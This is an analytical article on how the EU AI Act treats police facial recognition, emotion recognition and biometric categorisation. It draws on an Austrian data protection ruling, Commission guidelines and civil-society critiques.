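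The Austrian data protection authority has ruled against the police's use of facial recognition to identify a protester. In March 2023, police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna and later used facial recognition to compare his picture with a central database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped after finding no wrongdoing. He learned about the facial recognition only when he asked to see the data police held on him. The digital rights group epicenter.works filed a complaint for him and reported its success on 30 July 2026 in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

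The police had relied on section 75 of the Security Police Act, a general power to compare identification data. Parliament originally wrote it for fingerprint records, and it contains no explicit rules on facial recognition. According to epicenter.works, the authority accepted two objections based on the directive. The first was that national law must define the aims of the processing, the kinds of data and the purposes, and section 75 was too general to do so. The second was that the law itself must contain safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention, and that the police's internal precautions could not replace them.

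The group concludes that every facial recognition search since 2020 that relied only on this law was unlawful. This is the winning side's interpretation of a decision on one complaint, but it follows from the decision's reasoning, because the fault was in the law rather than in how police treated this man.

Article 26(10) might not have helped him even if it had been in force. Police were identifying an unknown person, so they could have claimed the exemption for first identifications if they had facts linking him to an offence. The older directive protected him better. But the decision does not rule out facial recognition, and the Austrian parliament could pass a more precise law in response.

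In Germany, for example, existing laws do not amount to a general ban, and proposed ones would expand police powers. The German parliament's research service notes that police may already compare photographs of wanted people with their internal databases. The governing coalition wants to let them search publicly available images on the internet as well. AlgorithmWatch (2026) reported in April that the draft legislation would let investigators use such searches to find witnesses as well as suspects. Article 26(10) would not clearly require authorisation to search for a witness, because its authorisation rule mentions only people suspected or convicted of an offence.

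### Companies and other authorities

EDRi and its Reclaim Your Face campaign have contradicted themselves about how the Act applies to users other than the police. In January 2024, the campaign complained that the Act's restrictions on live and retrospective facial recognition would not apply to private companies or administrative authorities. Four months later, EDRi wrote in the summary of its guide that the Act already prohibited both kinds of RBI for anyone other than the police. Further down in the same guide, EDRi acknowledges that the Act "does not ban" live RBI by others.

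The January version is closer to the law. EDRi based its later claim on recital 39, but the recital only records that national data protection authorities have already issued decisions prohibiting RBI for purposes other than law enforcement. The recital's preceding sentence, which the guide does not quote, says that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data "subject to limited exceptions". A supermarket that wants to use RBI to recognise shoplifters must therefore fit one of those exceptions. EDRi argues that none can ever apply to RBI. That is a reasonable position to take to court, but the Act does not adopt it.

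Even the January complaint was too sweeping, because retrospective RBI is high-risk whoever uses it. From December 2027, companies will have duties such as human oversight, but they will not need a court's permission. The line between police and others is also unclear. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law cited in the guide, thinks the Act's concept of law enforcement could cover a bank checking for money laundering.

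Data protection law is strict, but the Bundestag's researchers cite PimEyes and Clearview AI as an example of its limits in practice. Both have for some time collected photographs from the internet on a large scale and offered to match faces against them, although European data protection authorities consider this unlawful.

Governments can also try to write exceptions into national law. The German draft would let the federal migration office compare biometric data with images on the internet when it needs to establish the identity or nationality of a foreigner who has no valid passport. This may not count as *remote* identification, since the office is already dealing with the person. But it would give an authority outside the police a new power to search for faces, even when no crime is suspected.

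## Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation: partial bans

Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation analyse a face or voice without needing to identify the person. The final Act contains only part of the ban Parliament wanted on each.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits the sale and use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains how the Commission interprets this ban. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur.

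The ban covers only systems that work from biometric data, such as facial expressions, gait or typing rhythm. An employer may still use software that infers mood from the wording of a text. Software may also detect a visible expression, as when a broadcaster counts its newsreaders' smiles, provided it doesn't infer an emotion from it. A shop therefore can't use the lack of a smile to infer that an assistant is unhappy. Fatigue and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, so a haulage company can monitor its drivers for drowsiness.

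The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include job interviews, so the ban protects applicants as well as staff. It does not protect customers. A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees', and a supermarket may, with sufficient safeguards, scan customers for signs that someone is about to commit a robbery.

EDRi's guide for campaigners called the exception for medical and safety reasons "a concerning loophole". The Commission has since narrowed it considerably. Therapeutic use must involve certified medical devices, and employers may not use the exception to look for burnout or depression. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. An employer could measure the stress of someone operating dangerous machinery, but not use the results to assess their performance.

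EDRi and its partners had wanted the Commission to go further and rule out "aggression detection" as a safety tool. They made the request in *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*, a statement by the AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which Agence Europe's *NGOs call on European Commission to prioritise fundamental rights* dates to 16 January 2025. The Commission confirmed that inferring from a student's voice that they are furious and about to become violent is emotion recognition, but it did not say whether a school could defend such a system as protecting life.

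The European Commission has also been less strict where the employer is a police force. On its *Law Enforcement* page, it accepts monitoring officers' stress through wearable sensors or facial analysis for occupational health and safety, although its guidelines say that health and safety do not justify general stress monitoring at work.

### Was it illogical to leave out the police?

Outside workplaces and education, emotion recognition is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a police body camera that analyses a person's gait, posture and face and flags an "aggressive posture". On its page about policing, the Commission also lists software that analyses facial micro-expressions to judge whether a suspect's answers are credible. This second example supports the warning in Reclaim Your Face's January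 2024 statement that the Act would let police use AI to predict who is telling the truth.

High-risk status does not itself make these uses lawful. The Act lists biometric systems as high-risk only where other EU or national law permits them, according to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page. Police will not have to follow the Act's high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

EDRi said in December 2023 that the ban on emotion recognition "illogically omits the most harmful uses of all", meaning those in policing, border control and migration. Legislators gave their reasons for the ban in recital 44, so readers can check whether those reasons would also justify banning police and border use.

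They first expressed "serious concerns" in the recital about whether AI can identify emotions at all, because their expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. The recital lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings. These match the findings of *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which the Commission cites in its guidelines. The review found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they also express anger in other ways and scowl for other reasons, so a camera that detects a scowl has not necessarily detected anger. Researchers also knew too little about the effects of culture and context to assume that a pattern found in one group would hold in another.

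These problems do not depend on who operates the camera. An interrogation may even make them worse, since an innocent suspect can be as frightened as a guilty one. The review is weaker evidence against systems that combine the face with gait, voice or pupil movements, because it dealt with facial movements. However, the doubts in the recital apply to emotion recognition in general, and the European Commission repeated them in its 2026 draft when discussing the systems that remain high-risk. The Commission therefore doubts the scientific basis of a technology that the Act still lets police use.

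The recital also warns of discrimination and intrusion into people's rights. If software misreads people from some cultures more often than others, border control is a particularly bad place to use it because the people there come from all over the world.

The last reason is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. The European Commission itself describes "a significant degree of power imbalance" in policing, where the use of AI may lead to arrest or loss of liberty. Its *Migration, asylum and border control management* describes the people affected as often "in a particularly vulnerable position" and dependent on the authorities' decisions. A job applicant who dislikes a company's software can apply elsewhere more easily than an asylum seeker can choose another authority.

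All three reasons therefore apply to police and border use, and EDRi was right that the Act's own reasoning does not explain the omission. When the Council presidency asked member states to approve the text, it noted in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) that the ban applied "only" to workplaces and educational institutions, but it did not explain the omission either.

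The omission is easier to defend for some uses than for others. A defender could argue that police have weightier aims than employers, and that human oversight will catch the software's mistakes. In one of the Commission's examples, cameras at a concert detect an aggressive mood in part of the stadium, and the organisers send more security staff there. If the software is wrong, the likely harm is that a few guards are in the wrong place. In an interrogation, a wrong result could lead an officer to disbelieve a truthful suspect. The seriousness of a crime doesn't justify using a tool that can't tell truth from lies, and the officer has no independent way to check what the suspect feels.

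EDRi's claim that these are the "most harmful" uses is harder to establish, and its press release included no evidence for it. Employers and schools could have monitored far more people for hours every day, so the uses that the negotiators did ban might have caused more harm in total, even though a single mistake can do more harm in a police station than in an office.

The high-risk category may also be easy to avoid. The Commission leaves software that detects raised arms or "a fighting stance" off its list of high-risk police uses, and the Act does not treat visible gestures as emotions unless the software infers an emotion from them. A manufacturer could apparently change a camera's output from "aggression" to "fighting stance" and sell the camera to police without meeting the high-risk duties.

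### Which traits the categorisation ban covers

EDRi called the ban on biometric categorisation "purported" before it could read the legal text, and gave no specific reason. But the governments had sought exceptions for police in the final talks, which was grounds for suspicion. Seven weeks later, the Council of the European Union itself described the result as "a very limited prohibition".

Article 5(1)(g) prohibits AI systems that use biometric data to categorise individual people by inferring their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their religion or philosophical convictions, their political views, or whether they belong to a trade union. Unlike the ban on emotion recognition, this ban is not limited to workplaces and education. The Act does not count a feature as biometric categorisation if it is an inseparable and technically necessary part of another commercial service. The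 Commission's example is a filter that lets online shoppers preview a product on their own face.

EDRi objected in its guide that the list leaves out gender, gender identity, health and disability. More surprisingly, the ban mentions race but not ethnicity, although the GDPR protects "racial or ethnic origin" together. The European Commission concludes in its draft that inferring ethnic origin is high-risk rather than prohibited.

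| What the system does | Commission's example | Status under the Act, according to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Infers race | Deducing a person's race from their voice | Banned |
| Infers ethnic origin | Categorising airport passengers by face or gait | High-risk |
| Infers health | Detecting early signs of disease from a patient's gait | High-risk |
| Infers age or gender | Cameras at border crossings | Not high-risk, unless authorities use the results to assess the risk a traveller poses |
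| Sorts by skin or eye colour | Categorising people by the colour itself | Not banned |

The health example shows why legislators might have wanted to leave some traits out of the ban, since doctors have good reasons to use such a system. The airport example is much harder to justify, because it is difficult to see how a camera could infer passengers' ethnic origin from their faces without, in effect, inferring their race.

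EDRi and its partners had anticipated this problem in a January 2025 statement, in which the AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition asked the Commission to confirm that the ban also covers inferences about ethnicity and gender identity, because these could reveal race, sex life or sexual orientation. The February guidelines did not confirm this, and the 2026 draft contradicts it on ethnicity.

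### Can police sort people by skin colour?

In the January 2024 statement published by La Quadrature du Net, Reclaim Your Face warned that the Act was set to let police categorise people in CCTV feeds by skin colour. The campaign found this hard to reconcile with the EU's rules against discrimination.

An exception to the ban gives the claim some support. Article 5(1)(g) does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", or "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Recital 30 is narrower, since it ties categorisation, as well as labelling and filtering, to lawfully acquired datasets. Its examples are sorting images by hair or eye colour. Neither text mentions skin colour. Going by the recital, police could sort an archive of images, but it is less clear that they could sort people passing a live camera.

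The European Commission then interpreted the ban so that systems sorting people by skin colour do not need the exception. It says the Act bans a system that deduces race from a voice, but that one categorising people by skin or eye colour "would not be prohibited". On this view, sorting people by skin colour does not infer their race. The campaign's warning was therefore accurate under the Commission's reading of the Act. A system that sorts people by skin colour might also escape the high-risk rules, because the Commission reserves that category for systems that infer a sensitive trait.

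The distinction between skin colour and race makes sense when a witness has described a suspect and police filter footage by skin colour as they would by hair colour. It makes much less sense when a system marks every dark-skinned person in a railway station, because police would then be getting the racial sorting that the ban is meant to prevent, even if the output were labelled "skin colour".

The EU's data protection authorities had proposed a rule that would have avoided this problem. In 2021 they called for a general ban on using AI to recognise human features in publicly accessible spaces, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

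Other EU law still limits what police can do. Article 11(3) of the Law Enforcement Directive prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data such as race or ethnic origin. A police force that stopped people because software had marked them as dark-skinned would probably break that rule. The sorting alone would be harder to challenge if nobody could show that it had led to worse treatment. So the campaign's claim is true of the AI Act, but not of EU law as a whole.

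The exception also has uses that few people would oppose. Police can filter suspected child sexual abuse material by age, eye colour or scars to help identify victims. Developers can label faces by group to check that their training data represents everyone.

EDRi and its partners argued that only law enforcement may use the exception, and asked the Commission to correct its consultation text, which suggested otherwise. The Commission kept its interpretation that anyone may label or filter lawfully acquired data. The wording supports the Commission's reading, since "in the area of law enforcement" most naturally modifies only "categorising".

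### The April 2024 assessment and enforcement

EDRi, Amnesty, Access Now and other groups jointly assessed the final text in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (AlgorithmWatch, 2024), published on 3 April 2024. They called the partial bans "an important signal" that the EU was prepared to draw red lines, but feared that the loopholes could suggest that some biometric mass surveillance and AI-driven discrimination were legitimate.

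The assessment wrongly describes both emotion recognition and biometric categorisation as prohibited in workplaces and education but still allowed for police and migration authorities. This is true only of emotion recognition. The groups also wrote that none of the bans "meaningfully apply to the migration context", which is too sweeping, because border guards may not use AI to infer a traveller's religion from their face.

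EDRi's complaint about secrecy is stronger. Police and migration authorities will register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public can't see, and they don't have to publish summaries of their fundamental rights impact assessments. EDRi adds in its guide that the duty to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition does not apply to law enforcement. A suspect might therefore never learn that software had assessed their honesty, which would make it hard to complain.

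National authorities have been able to enforce both bans since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the Commission's guidelines are not binding, an authority or court could still decide that sorting people by skin colour amounts to inferring their race.
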